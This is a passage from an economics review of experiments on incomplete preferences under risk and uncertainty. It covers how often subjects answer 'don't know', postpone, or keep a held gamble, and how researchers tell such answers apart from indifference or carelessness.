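Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the method is not incentive compatible. They also object that some people may prefer a coin toss between two gambles to either gamble, and have no way to teach the algorithm this. Ana would be such a person if she followed maxmin expected utility with linear utility. One of the actual questions compared (5, 19) with (14, 2), and she would value each gamble at its worst-case expected payoff of $9.20. A fair coin toss between them averages $9.50 if the word is not a verb and $10.50 if it is, so its worst-case expected payoff is $9.80. Her ranking is complete, and her accurate answer is "exactly the same". But none of the four answers expresses her preference for a coin toss, and she might well choose "I don't know".

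### Gaps per person and gaps per question

When the two gambles were different, Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects answered as follows:

| Answer | Reference gamble (9, 11) | Reference gamble (14, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't know | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Exactly the same | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Reference is better | 55.3% | 15.4% |
| Other gamble is better | 38.1% | 76.8% |

The two "don't know" rates average 2.7%. Of the 639 subjects, 252 (39%) answered "don't know" at least once, and the rest ranked every pair or called it a tie. Those 252 gave an average of 3.3 "don't know" answers in 50 questions, and the most anyone gave was 17.

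These figures have barely changed between versions of the paper. Nielsen and Rigotti already reported 39% in the first draft, from May 2022, before they added the third wave and the second algorithm. They again report 39% of people and about 3% of comparisons in a copy dated March 2024, which may be the 2024 version that Halevy and colleagues cite. There seems to be no journal version. Nielsen's January 2024 CV and Rigotti's home page both list the study as a working paper.

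"Don't know" answers are concentrated in a minority of people rather than spread evenly across everyone. If everyone had said "don't know" at the same average rate of 2.7%, independently on each question, about 73% of subjects would have said it at least once in 48 questions (our arithmetic), nearly twice the actual share. We would also expect fewer than one person in a sample of 639 to have said it at least seven times, let alone 17.

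The 39% also depends on how many questions people answered. Someone with gaps on three of the 48 questions would have had about an even chance of showing a gap if they had answered only ten of the 48, chosen at random. With a single question, about 3% of people would have shown a gap. Two experiments can therefore report very different shares of people with incomplete preferences because one asked more questions.

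At least 39% of subjects violate completeness, which requires a person to be able to rank every pair of options, so that a single gap violates it. The 2.7% matters more to an experimenter who wants to estimate attitudes to risk from forced choices, because it is the share of answers in which subjects would have to pick a gamble without knowing which they prefer. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well for simple gambles like these.

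People reported few gaps compared with what the theories allow. If Ana is vague about both the odds (30% to 40%) and her attitude to risk (linear to logarithmic), she cannot rank the gambles in 26 of the 48 questions. If she is sure that she is risk-neutral and vague only about the odds, she still has 12 gaps. The 252 people who reported gaps averaged 3.3. As the theories predict, real subjects had more trouble with (14, 2) than with (9, 11). Of Ana's 26 gaps, 15 involve (14, 2) and 11 involve (9, 11).

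One reading is that most people are much less vague than Ana. Another, which Nielsen and Rigotti find reasonable, is that people use rules of thumb to settle comparisons they would otherwise leave open. Someone who always takes the gamble with the higher minimum payoff, for example, needs to think about the odds only when the minimums tie. People may also not notice that they cannot rank some gambles. The 39% counts only those who did notice, and adding everyone who reversed a stated preference in the forced choices raises the share to 98%.

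### Differences between subjects

Subject 100, one of three subjects Nielsen and Rigotti describe in detail, had no gaps in their preferences and behaved exactly like a risk-neutral person who was sure that the chance of a verb was 50%. The subject reported indifference only between gambles that averaged the same amount at those odds, such as (9, 11) and (12, 8), which both average $10.

Subject 359 put the chance of a verb between 40% and 80%, and could not rank many of the gambles against the references. The rankings they did give were consistent with one another. In most of the pairs they could not rank, a risk-neutral person would switch from one gamble to the other at some probability between 40% and 80%. Bewley's theory predicts this pattern, but vague tastes could also have produced it.

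Subject 92 had 14 gaps, among the most in the sample, but said they were sure that the chance of a verb was 40%. If that certainty was genuine, vague beliefs cannot explain the gaps, so Nielsen and Rigotti attribute them to vague tastes, as they do with most of the gaps in the sample. Vague tastes could plausibly explain the number of gaps. Someone who was certain of 40%, but unsure whether their utility was linear or logarithmic, would also have 14 gaps in these questions (our arithmetic), though not necessarily the same 14.

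Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether five characteristics predicted who reported a gap: gender, age, education, socioeconomic status and whether the person invested. They used the 302 subjects for whom they had full background information. Only gender predicted reporting a gap, with women more likely to do so. By our arithmetic, the difference is about 14 percentage points near the average rate of 39%, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 25 points. This result needs repeating in another sample, because when researchers test five characteristics that have no effect, at least one will look significant nearly a quarter of the time. Even if it holds up, women may just be more willing than men to report gaps, rather than having more of them.

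## Does "I don't know" mean something other than indifference or carelessness?

Someone who answers "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2" may be unable to rank them, may think they are equally good, or may be clicking through the survey without reading it. Nielsen and Rigotti ran several checks to distinguish these possibilities. The results make it likely that most of these answers were deliberate, though two of the checks are weaker evidence than they seem.

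### Comparing a gamble with itself

When subjects compared each reference gamble with itself, the right answer was "exactly the same", and 93% gave it each time. Fewer than 1% said they didn't know, which leaves about 6% who claimed to prefer one of two identical gambles.

The answers appeared in random order, so a subject who clicked without looking would choose each of the four equally often. If blind clicking produced the 7% of wrong answers, about a third of them, or 2.3% of all answers, should have been "don't know". The actual figure was less than half that, so careless subjects don't seem to favour "don't know". In the other 48 questions, 2.7% of answers were "don't know", and most of these were probably not careless mistakes.

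Careless slips could more easily account for the share of people who answered "don't know" at least once. If every subject gave that answer by mistake on 1% of questions, independently, 38% of them would do so at least once in 48 questions (our arithmetic), almost the same as the 39% in the data. But those 38% would average 1.25 such answers each, while the subjects who actually gave the answer averaged 3.3. So slips could explain many of the people who said "don't know" only once, but not those who said it five or ten times.

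Subjects were sometimes careless. In four of the 48 questions, one gamble paid more whatever the word was, as with (16, 3) against (14, 2). Subjects ranked the better gamble higher 89% of the time, so about one answer in ten was wrong even when the right answer was obvious.

### Near and far gambles

Nielsen and Rigotti also measured how far each gamble was from the reference gamble, treating the payoffs as points on a graph:

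distance between (a, b) and (c, d) = √((a − c)² + (b − d)²).

Subjects said "exactly the same" about gambles close to the reference and "don't know" about gambles farther away. For both reference gambles, the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The last column below, which we calculated ourselves, gives the average distance from the reference for all 24 gambles that subjects compared with it.

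| Reference gamble | "Exactly the same" | "Don't know" | All 24 gambles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (9, 11) | 4.72 | 6.32 | 6.09 |
| (14, 2) | 5.96 | 9.20 | 9.63 |

Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that people find small trade-offs easier to make than large ones. Bewley's theory implies something similar. Suppose Ana is risk-neutral, thinks the chance of a verb is between 30% and 40%, and is considering swapping (14, 2) for another gamble. If the other gamble pays $1 less when the word is not a verb, she cannot rank the two when it pays between $1.50 and $2.33 more for a verb. If it pays $6 less, that range is $9 to $14. The range therefore widens as the gambles get further apart, whereas someone with a single probability is indifferent at only one amount, however far apart they are.

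The last column weakens this evidence, though, because the "don't know" answers are about as far from the reference as gambles in general. People who pressed "don't know" at random would have produced nearly the same averages. The "exactly the same" answers, however, are unusually close to the reference. The distances therefore show that people use the two answers differently, but don't rule out carelessness.

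### Why are ties so common?

Subjects reported ties in 4.5% of comparisons and gaps in 2.7%. In theory, ties should be rarer than gaps, because a one-cent improvement is enough to break a tie. This experiment used whole-dollar payoffs, which makes exact ties more likely, but people also report ties that don't exist.

Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, showed 113 people pairs of lines on a screen and paid them up to $10 for picking the longer one. Subjects knew that one line was always longer, but in half the trials they could leave the choice to a coin flip. All but 21 did so at least once. They chose the coin flip in 19% of trials when the lines differed by one pixel in 240, and in 2% when they differed by 30 pixels. They were also inconsistent. Each subject saw each pair five times with the coin flip available. There were 518 cases where a subject used it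 at least once for a pair, but they used it all five times in only 3 of those cases. If people treat small differences between gambles the same way, that would explain why ties are common in Nielsen and Rigotti's data and involve gambles close to the reference.

Ties are also common when people choose between goods. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, offered 138 people menus of gift-card pairs, each worth £20, and let them pick more than one. When there were only two options, subjects picked both 16% of the time. For 100 of the subjects, a stable ranking explained most of their choices, and 83 of those rankings contained at least one tie. Bouacida also found widespread indifference in a similar experiment. Allowing for incomplete preferences did not explain any more of the choices there.

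Gerasimou's subjects could not answer "don't know", so some who picked both options may have been unable to rank them. Some of Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects may likewise have said "exactly the same" when they had no idea which gamble was better. If so, the 2.7% understates how often people cannot rank gambles.

### What dominance predicts

Suppose a subject cannot rank (8, 13) against (9, 11). In the theories of Bewley, Aumann, and Galaabaatar and Karni, this means that at least one combination of belief and attitude to risk that the subject takes seriously favours (8, 13). A gamble that pays more than (8, 13) is even better under that combination, so the subject cannot prefer (9, 11) to it. By the same reasoning, if a gamble pays less than (8, 13), the subject cannot prefer it to (9, 11).

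The gambles in the experiment range from worse than (8, 13) to better than it. The better ones pay at least as much whatever the word is, and more in at least one case, while the worse ones pay less.

| Position | Gambles | What the theories allow against (9, 11) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above | (8, 17), (9, 14), (10, 13) | Better, or impossible to rank |
| Middle | (8, 13) | Impossible to rank |
| Below | (7, 10), (6, 12) | Worse, or impossible to rank |

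For every "don't know" answer, Nielsen and Rigotti looked at the same subject's strict preferences about the gambles above and below. Of the preferences about gambles above, 87% went in the direction the theories allow, as did 78% of those about gambles below. They take this as evidence that the "don't know" answers are systematic.

But a subject could do well on this test while pressing "don't know" at random. In the example, (9, 14) and (10, 13) also pay at least as much as (9, 11), and (7, 10) pays less. Almost everyone will therefore rank these three against (9, 11) in the permitted direction, whatever they think of (8, 13). By our arithmetic, a subject who puts the chance of a verb at one third, can rank every pair, and presses "don't know" at random would score 91% above and 94% below if risk-neutral, and 79% above and 55% below with logarithmic utility. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects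 scored between these two cases, so the agreement rates are not strong evidence that "don't know" answers reflect real gaps in preferences.

The test doesn't separate gaps in preferences from ties either. When Nielsen and Rigotti repeated it for "exactly the same" answers, the rates were 89% and 79%. The small-improvement test would separate them better. If a subject is indifferent between (8, 13) and (9, 11), they must strictly prefer (9, 14) to (9, 11), because (9, 14) pays more than (8, 13) either way. If they cannot rank (8, 13) against (9, 11), they may also be unable to rank some gambles better than (8, 13) against (9, 11). The published rates cover only strict preferences, so they leave out the answers needed to distinguish gaps from ties.

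### Slow answers

People who aren't paying attention tend to click quickly. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects took 8.84 seconds on average to report a strict preference, 9.73 seconds to report a tie, and 10.49 seconds to say "don't know". This is only weak evidence against carelessness, because a difference as large as the one between "don't know" and strict preference would arise by chance about 8% of the time. In the forced choices, subjects took about as long on pairs they had been unable to rank (7.68 seconds) as on pairs they had ranked (7.59 seconds).

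Slow answers also don't distinguish gaps from ties. In Duffy and Smith's experiment, subjects took longer to choose the coin flip than to choose either line, even the wrong one. Gerasimou's subjects took 7.6 seconds to pick both of two options and 5.8 seconds to pick one, though he points out that picking both meant ticking an extra box.

A Dutch survey offers better evidence on attention. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations, and 26% answered "Don't know" at least once. These answers took longer and typically came early in the series, whereas tired or bored respondents would be more likely to give up near the end. Comparing health with income is a different task from comparing two money gambles,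 but the survey shows that people can answer "don't know" while still paying attention.

Nielsen and Rigotti also asked their subjects to explain their answers. Of those who had said "don't know" at least once, 84% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, didn't know how to compare them, or both. Of those who never said it, 91% said they had always preferred one of the gambles. Under 1% said they distrusted the algorithm, which suggests that few people avoided "don't know" because they feared what the algorithm would do with it. Subjects chose these reasons from a list after the fact, so their answers are only modest evidence that "don't know" means something other than indifference or carelessness.

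### Hiding the payoffs

If people answer "don't know" because they really don't know which gamble they prefer, they should give that answer more often when they have less information. Nielsen and Rigotti tested this with 200 new subjects by replacing some payoffs with symbols, written here as *x* and *y*. The subjects knew that each symbol stood for an amount between $0 and $20, and that the same symbol always stood for the same amount.

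| Comparison | Strict preference | Exactly the same | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (14, *x*) and (14, *x*) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| (14, *x*) and (8, *x*) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| (14, *x*) and (14, *y*) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
| First pair with formulas | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second pair with formulas | 39% | 11% | 51% |

In the first two rows, the missing number makes no difference to the ranking, and hardly anyone said "don't know". In the other three rows, between 36% and 51% did. Overall, 76% of these subjects said "don't know" at least once. This is the best evidence against carelessness, because people who ignore the question can't respond so strongly to its content. It also suggests that most people are willing to say "don't know" when they need to, so reluctance probably doesn't explain the low rate in the main experiment.

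It is less clear that "don't know" means the same thing in both experiments. In the second pair with formulas, both gambles paid $5 if the word was not a verb. If it was, one paid 6 + 5*x* − 2(*y* + 1) and the other paid 8 − *y* + 3*x* − (2 × 3). A subject could work out with some algebra that the first pays more whenever *y* is less than 2*x* + 2. If every value from $0 to $20 is equally likely, that happens about 80% of the time (our arithmetic). Many of the 51% who said "don't know" may not have wanted to do the algebra, or may have meant that they needed to know *x* and *y*. Subjects in the main experiment could see every payoff.

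The third row also shows that the answers can be hard to tell apart. Nothing favours *x* over *y*, so "exactly the same" and "don't know" are both reasonable answers. The people who gave them had the same information and may have been in much the same state of mind. An experimenter could test this by slightly raising the 14 in one of the gambles and seeing who then prefers it.

### Does it pay to answer truthfully?

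Nielsen and Rigotti's payment method isn't incentive compatible, but they argue that it works in practice, using a standard from Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). Under that standard, telling people how a payment method works should make them more truthful, and most people shown only the possible payments should pick the one that the theory says is best for them.

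Danz and colleagues tested a popular method of paying people for stated beliefs, and it failed both conditions. They told students the chance that a red urn had been drawn, so the researchers knew what a truthful answer would be. When the chance was 80%, a student who reported 80% had an 84% chance of winning $8, and one who reported 70% still had an 83% chance. Students who saw such figures gave more false answers than students who didn't, and their errors tended towards 50%. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs fail in practice.

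The comparison is awkward for Nielsen and Rigotti, because fewer of their subjects reported gaps (31% instead of 41%) when everyone saw how the algorithm worked. They think the details confused people, and cite Danz and colleagues' finding that detailed explanations can distort answers. But by Danz and colleagues' first condition, a method has failed if people answer less truthfully once they know how it works. If the explanation instead made people more truthful, 41% was too high. Researchers could check answers about the urns, but they can't check these, because no outsider knows which gambles a subject can really rank.

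Subjects who chose to read the details were about seven points more likely to report a gap than those who chose not to. This is the opposite pattern, but people who click for more information may also differ in other ways. Nielsen and Rigotti did not test the second condition.

It is harder to use these checks to answer Halevy and colleagues' objection that subjects cannot teach the algorithm to toss a coin for them. Someone who says "don't know" because they want a coin toss would still say "exactly the same" about two identical gambles. They would also tend to say "don't know" about gambles that are far apart, because a coin toss offers the most protection when one gamble pays well in the cases where the other pays badly.

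When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact odds, 37% still said "don't know" at least once, which counts against this explanation. A subject who follows maxmin expected utility gains nothing from a coin toss once the odds are known, so a wish to hedge against unknown odds cannot explain those answers, but a taste for randomising at known odds still could.

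## What do people do when they may stay unsure, postpone or keep what they have?

Nielsen and Rigotti used an algorithm so that they would not have to choose for subjects who said "don't know". Other experimenters have given unsure subjects simpler options. Some choose on the subject's behalf or ask for a best guess, some charge a small fee to postpone the choice, and some give the subject one gamble and offer to exchange it. The shares they report range from about 10% to 87%, largely because the methods measure different things.

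### Saying "unsure"

Cohen, Jaffray and Said ran early experiments of this kind, reported in *Individual Behavior under Risk and under Uncertainty* (1985) and a 1987 follow-up. They studied choices both with and without known probabilities, so their results bear on subjective uncertainty. Subjects could say they were undecided, and about 10% did. The experimenter then chose for them.

This procedure gives people who cannot rank two gambles no clear reason to say so. Someone who cannot rank (14, 2) and (9, 11) has no objection to letting the experimenter choose or to picking one themselves. Someone who is exactly indifferent also loses nothing by handing the choice over. When the odds are unknown, a subject may also want to keep the choice because they suspect that the experimenter knows more about the event.

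In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney let 900 online participants skip a question and take a substitute lottery instead. Adeney fixed the substitute in advance but did not disclose it, so participants could not work out whether they would gain by skipping. They left about 10% to 15% of answers in the first part unspecified. Some may still have skipped to save effort, or because they guessed that the substitute was generous.

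*On Preference Imprecision* (Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, 2015) used price lists. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes how they worked. Each row offered the same lottery against a sure sum, which rose by a small step from one row to the next. In each row, subjects marked whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. Those who were unsure in several rows then had to give their best estimate of the row where they would switch. If the row that counted for payment was one of their unsure rows, this estimate determined what they received.

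In this experiment 87% of subjects marked some rows as unsure. A price list is very good at finding gaps because it moves in small steps from sums that are clearly too low to sums that are clearly too high, so it passes through any range the person cannot rank. For example, when Ana was vague only about her attitude to risk, she could not rank (14, 2) against any sum between $7.32 and $10. In a list with 50-cent steps she would be unsure in five rows, from $7.50 to $9.50. If an experimenter had asked her about a single sum of $7 or $11, she could easily have ranked the gamble against it.

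The weakness is that subjects have no financial reason to report the range accurately. Ana earns the same whether she marks one, five or ten rows as unsure, as long as she names the same switching point. A subject who could rank every row with a moment's thought might mark several as unsure just because that option was available. Since everyone had to name a switching point, the 87% includes people who may have had a good idea of what the lottery was worth to them.

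### Paying to postpone

Costa-Gomes and colleagues retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide, and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if the shop had stocked only that one. If people postpone when they cannot rank their options, experimenters can look for incomplete preferences by letting people pay to postpone. The price is meant to discourage those who are merely indifferent, since they gain nothing by waiting.

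Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, added the small-improvement test to a design that lets subjects postpone their choice. Suppose the options are a sure $9 and a lottery with known odds. The subject can commit today to a slightly larger sum, such as $9.20, or to a slightly better version of the lottery, or can keep both original options and choose between them a week later. Someone who prefers one option, or finds them equally good, should commit to an improved option today. Danan and Ziegelmeyer count the pair as unranked when the subject would rather postpone than commit to either improved option.

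The researchers concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete", and that allowing for this did not overturn the usual finding that people are risk-averse. But a person with complete preferences may also pay to keep options open for a week. For example, someone might prefer the lottery in an ordinary week but the $9 if a bill arrived. That person can rank every plan available today and still want to wait to see whether one comes.

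Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested postponement with consumer goods at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and again in 2018. Subjects saw menus of two to five headsets that cost about the same but differed in brand and features. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, and the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu, and one subject in four won the headset they had chosen. Winners who had postponed paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who switched from one headset to another paid £4 or £6.

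Of the 154 subjects who could postpone, 54 (35%) did so at least once. Those 54 postponed nearly half of their choices, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects, of whom 39% reported gaps, typically left only a few pairs unranked. Headsets may be harder to compare than small sums of money. The fee was also tiny in practice, because subjects paid it only if they won and the draw had picked the menu they had postponed. In the second experiment, one postponement cost about half a penny on average (by our calculation), so even a slight wish to delay could justify it.

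In the first experiment, 58 subjects, or about four in ten of those who could postpone, did so at least once when the menu had only one headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues dropped them from the analysis, reasoning that paying to postpone makes no sense with one option and so makes a subject's other postponements hard to interpret. If they had stayed in, the share would have been 53% instead of 35% (our arithmetic). The second experiment had no single-item menus, so it could not identify such people.

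In the first experiment, subjects knew they could try out the headsets before their final choice, so postponing could give them more information. In the second experiment, subjects learned nothing new, but the share who postponed was not significantly different. Subjects therefore do not seem to postpone mainly to get more information.

### Are choices more consistent when people can wait?

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that people often contradict themselves because experimenters force them to choose between options they cannot compare. If so, people who can postpone should contradict themselves less in the choices they do make. Costa-Gomes and colleagues looked for subjects who chose one headset over another from one menu and reversed that choice in a different menu. Among those who could postpone, 71% never reversed a choice, compared with 57% of those who had to choose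 every time.

Part of the difference arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated subjects who picked headsets at random from the menus where each real subject had made a choice. About 10% of the simulated subjects in the postponement group were perfectly consistent, compared with almost none in the forced group. Subtracting these shares from those of the real subjects leaves 61% in the postponement group and 57% in the forced group, which cuts the gap from 14 points to 4.

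There is better evidence in a personality questionnaire that the subjects filled in at the end, with items such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision". Among the third who scored as most indecisive, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could postpone. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. So the option to postpone made a difference mainly to the people who ought to need it. (These figures do not include the correction for fewer choices, which probably matters more for indecisive people, since they postpone more.)

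Some subjects' postponements also formed a sensible pattern. One subject chose headset V from a menu of V, W and Y, and chose Z from a menu of Z, W and Y, but postponed when offered V and Z together, and again when all four were on the menu. Someone who prefers both V and Z to the others but cannot rank V against Z would behave this way. Under the general rule, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues call dominant choice, a person picks an item if it is better than everything else on the menu and otherwise postpones. For 81% of the subjects who postponed, this rule fitted their choices better than standard utility maximisation did, although utility maximisation is easy to beat here because a utility maximiser never postpones. Dominant choice fitted 30% of these subjects perfectly.

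The advantage for people who could postpone did not clearly extend to gambles. Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran a third experiment in Alicante, with 15 pairs of money lotteries, and found no significant overall difference in consistency between those who could postpone and those who could not. Among those who could, subjects who did postpone were more consistent than those who never did.

### Picking several items at once

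Someone who postpones may be unable to rank the options, or may be indifferent and unwilling to bother choosing. In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), Gerasimou tried to tell these cases apart by extending the gift-card experiment, in which subjects could pick more than one item from a menu. A new group of 141 people could also postpone choosing at a small cost.

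The payments discouraged subjects from picking items they liked less. At the end, a random draw again selected one menu. Subjects who had picked only some of its items could choose among those and keep all their cash, but they lost money if they now wanted something else. Subjects who had picked every item received one at random, which is harmless only for someone happy with any of them.

Gerasimou excluded a few people who always gave the same kind of answer. Of the remaining 135, 69 (51%) postponed at least once, but only 7.4% of all decisions were postponed. The rate fell from about 12% with two options to 7% with three and 4% with four, whereas it would have risen if large menus had simply overwhelmed people.

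Under dominant choice, these data separate ties from gaps directly, because a person picks two items if they are tied for best and postpones if there is no best item. But someone with gaps might instead pick every item that nothing else on the menu beats. That person never postpones, and picks two such items whether they are tied or impossible to rank.

Larger menus can then help show whether someone finds two options equally good or cannot rank them. Suppose someone picks both the coffee-shop cards and the bookshop cards when only those two are available. When the experimenter adds restaurant cards, they pick the bookshop and restaurant cards but not the coffee-shop cards. They must prefer the restaurant cards to the coffee-shop cards, but they do not prefer them to the bookshop cards. If they found the coffee-shop and bookshop cards equally good, they would prefer the restaurant cards to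 both. So they cannot rank the coffee-shop cards against the bookshop cards. This is the small-improvement test with a third product in place of the extra fifty cents.

Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, applied both rules to all the subjects, including those who could not postpone. Incomplete preferences best explained 22% of subjects and ordinary utility maximisation best explained 33%. Neither explained the other 45% well. The 22% is much lower than the 51% who postponed at least once because subjects count towards it only if their 50 decisions fit a stable set of preferences, at least approximately.

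The experiment also supports the suspicion that some people pick the whole menu because they cannot decide. Subjects who could not postpone picked the whole menu 8.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for those who could.

### Postponing choices between lotteries

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, used money lotteries with stated probabilities. Their 308 subjects, in St Andrews and Bonn, saw 15 menus five times each and could postpone the choice every time by answering "I'm not choosing now". If a draw at the end picked a menu they had postponed, they chose then and paid a fee of 50 pence or cents. They received no new information in the meantime.

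Over the 75 decisions, 27% of subjects postponed at least once. Subjects postponed 2.1% of all decisions (our calculation), close to the 2.7% of comparisons that Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects left unranked, even though the two studies used different events, payments and answer options.

Subjects postponed much more often on some pairs than on others. The table shows three of the pairs, with amounts in euros and how often subjects postponed, by our calculation.

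| First lottery | Second lottery | Average payoffs | Postponed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of 0, 60% of 10, 30% of 20 | 20% chance of 0, 50% of 10, 30% of 20 | 12 and 11 | 0.8% |
| 25% chance of 0, 30% of 10, 45% of 20 | 25% chance of 0, 40% of 9, 35% of 24 | 12 and 12 | 3.8% |
| 62.5% chance of 0, 15% of 10, 22.5% of 20 | 62.5% chance of 0, 20% of 9, 17.5% of 24 | 6 and 6 | 12.5% |

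In the top row the first lottery is plainly better, so hardly anyone should postpone. The bottom row adds a coin toss to the middle row. On heads, the subject plays the lottery from the middle row, and on tails, they get nothing. The theories of Bewley, Aumann, and Galaabaatar and Karni all keep the independence axiom, which implies that a person who can rank either the middle or the bottom pair can rank the other in the same order. Yet subjects postponed three times as often in the bottom row as in the middle row.

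Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that the awkward percentages and low stakes discouraged people from choosing. If so, many subjects postponed because working out their preference was not worth the trouble, not because they lacked one. This matters for the total because the bottom pair alone accounts for 40% of all postponements. In the other 14 menus, subjects postponed 1.4% of the time, barely more than the 1.0% in the two pairs where one lottery was plainly better.

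The share of subjects who postponed stayed between 15% and 16% in every round, while the share whose choices violated transitivity fell from 25% in the first round to 12% in the last. Dohmen and Gerasimou link this to Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative gaps in preferences, which more thought or information could close, and assertive gaps, which a person has reason to leave open. The steady rate of postponing fits assertive gaps, but it would also fit a constant reluctance to do the calculations. Only 7% of subjects postponed all five times they saw some menu, so most of those who postponed chose from the same menu on another occasion.

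### Keeping the gamble one holds

Bewley's inertia assumption predicts that people who cannot rank two gambles will keep the one they have. Suppose a subject holds a ticket that pays $10 if a ball from an urn is red, and thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls are red and the rest black. The experimenter offers to exchange it for a ticket that pays $10 on black, plus ten cents whatever the color. If 40% of the balls are red, the subject's ticket is worth $4 and the offer $6.10, but if 60% are red, the ticket is worth $6 and the offer $4.10. The subject therefore cannot rank them and keeps the red ticket. A risk-neutral person who thought the chance of red was exactly 50% would accept the exchange. So would someone who followed maxmin expected utility, because the worst case improves from $4 to $4.10.

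But people also refuse exchanges because they fear regret. Someone who swaps a red ticket for a black one and then sees a red ball may feel worse than someone who held a black ticket all along and lost. Such a person may be able to rank every pair of gambles once expected regret counts as part of the outcome. The two explanations differ when the odds are known, because regret can still make people keep a gamble but vague beliefs cannot.

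Sautua (2017), in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, measured how much fear of regret and indecision caused by ambiguity each lead people to keep what they have. Participants in each group chose between two simple gambles for real money, one of which was the status quo, and conditions varied between groups. Sautua found that the two reasons were equally important. On this evidence, an experimenter who treated every refusal to exchange as a sign of incomplete preferences would count far too many.

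Sautua (2016) found a related pattern in an experiment on diversification. People spread their money across gambles more when the odds were unknown than when they were known. The extra diversification came from people who stuck with a status quo gamble when they could not diversify. Sautua notes that the major theories of choice under ambiguity cannot account for this combination, so it is some of the more direct evidence for gaps in preferences under subjective uncertainty. However, a comparison between groups measures only how much a condition changes average behaviour, so we cannot infer from it how many individuals have gaps.

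Postponing also has several causes. *The psychology of doing nothing* (Anderson, 2003) reviewed research on choice deferral, attachment to the status quo and other ways of avoiding decisions. The causes included preference uncertainty, anticipated regret, the difficulty of selecting an option, and the costs and benefits of delay.

### Why the shares cannot be compared directly

| Method | Study | Domain | What happens to an unsure subject | Result |
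| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saying "undecided" | Cohen, Jaffray and Said | Gambles with known and unknown odds | The experimenter chooses | About 10% undecided |
| Skipping the question | Adeney | Lotteries | Gets an undisclosed lottery | 10–15% of answers |
| Marking rows in a price list | Cubitt and colleagues | Lotteries with known odds | Gets what their switching point implies | 87% of people |
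| Postponing for a week | Danan and Ziegelmeyer | Lotteries with known odds | Gives up a small improvement | "Significantly incomplete" |
| Postponing | Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Headsets | May pay £1 or 50p | 35% of people |
| Postponing or picking several | Gerasimou | Gift cards | May pay a small fee | 51% of people, 7.4% of decisions |
| Postponing | Dohmen and Gerasimou | Lotteries with known odds | May pay 50 pence or cents | 27% of people, 2.1% of decisions |
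| Keeping a gamble | Sautua | Gambles with unknown odds | Keeps what they hold | Indecision as important as regret |

Some of these figures count people and others count answers. Dohmen and Gerasimou's data give four different rates: 2% of decisions were postponed, 7% of people always postponed at some menu, 15% postponed in a given round, and 27% postponed at least once. The rates also depend on the questions asked. A price list takes each subject through the range where they are likely to be unsure, while a fixed set of pairs may miss it.

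The methods also detect different kinds of unsure people. Postponing makes most sense for someone who expects the choice to get easier. A person who is certain that they will never be able to rank two gambles has little reason to pay for a delay and may as well pick one now. Postponement can therefore miss the most lasting gaps in people's preferences. Saying "unsure" costs nothing, so it can reveal those gaps, but it also picks up passing hesitation.

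Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design that would combine two of the methods by letting subjects defer some choices within a price list. Running both methods on the same people and lotteries would show how much of the difference between 27% and 87% comes from the method.

Most of these experiments bear only indirectly on subjective uncertainty. When the experimenter states the odds, any gaps in preferences must come from vague attitudes to risk or from difficulty comparing the options. The experiments with headsets and gift cards involve no gamble. Only Sautua, and Cohen, Jaffray and Said, studied gambles with unknown odds, where the vague beliefs in Bewley's theory could affect preferences.

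## Does handing the choice to a coin show that preferences are incomplete?

Someone who cannot rank two gambles can also let a coin decide, which is free and immediate. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered subjects a coin toss between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds. About half chose the toss more often than they would if they assigned a single probability to the unknown odds or followed maxmin expected utility. But some people with complete preferences also have reason to toss a coin, and a later experiment by the same researchers suggests that such people account for a good part of this result.

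### Twenty-one choices between two urns

The subjects were 55 people at Maastricht University, most of them business and economics students. They picked a winning colour, then chose between two urns that each held 100 red and black balls. They won €15 if the ball drawn from their urn was that colour, and nothing otherwise.

Subjects knew the contents of Urn A, which held 100 winning balls in the first row of the list and five fewer in each row after that, down to none. Urn B was the same in every row, and nobody in the room knew what was in it. A colleague with no other role in the experiment had filled it as he liked and sealed it. One of the 21 rows, drawn at random, determined the payment.

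In each row, subjects could choose Urn A, Urn B, or a middle option labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns". Choosing the middle option amounted to a coin toss, because a fair random device then picked the urn.

### Why a complete ranking usually allows one toss

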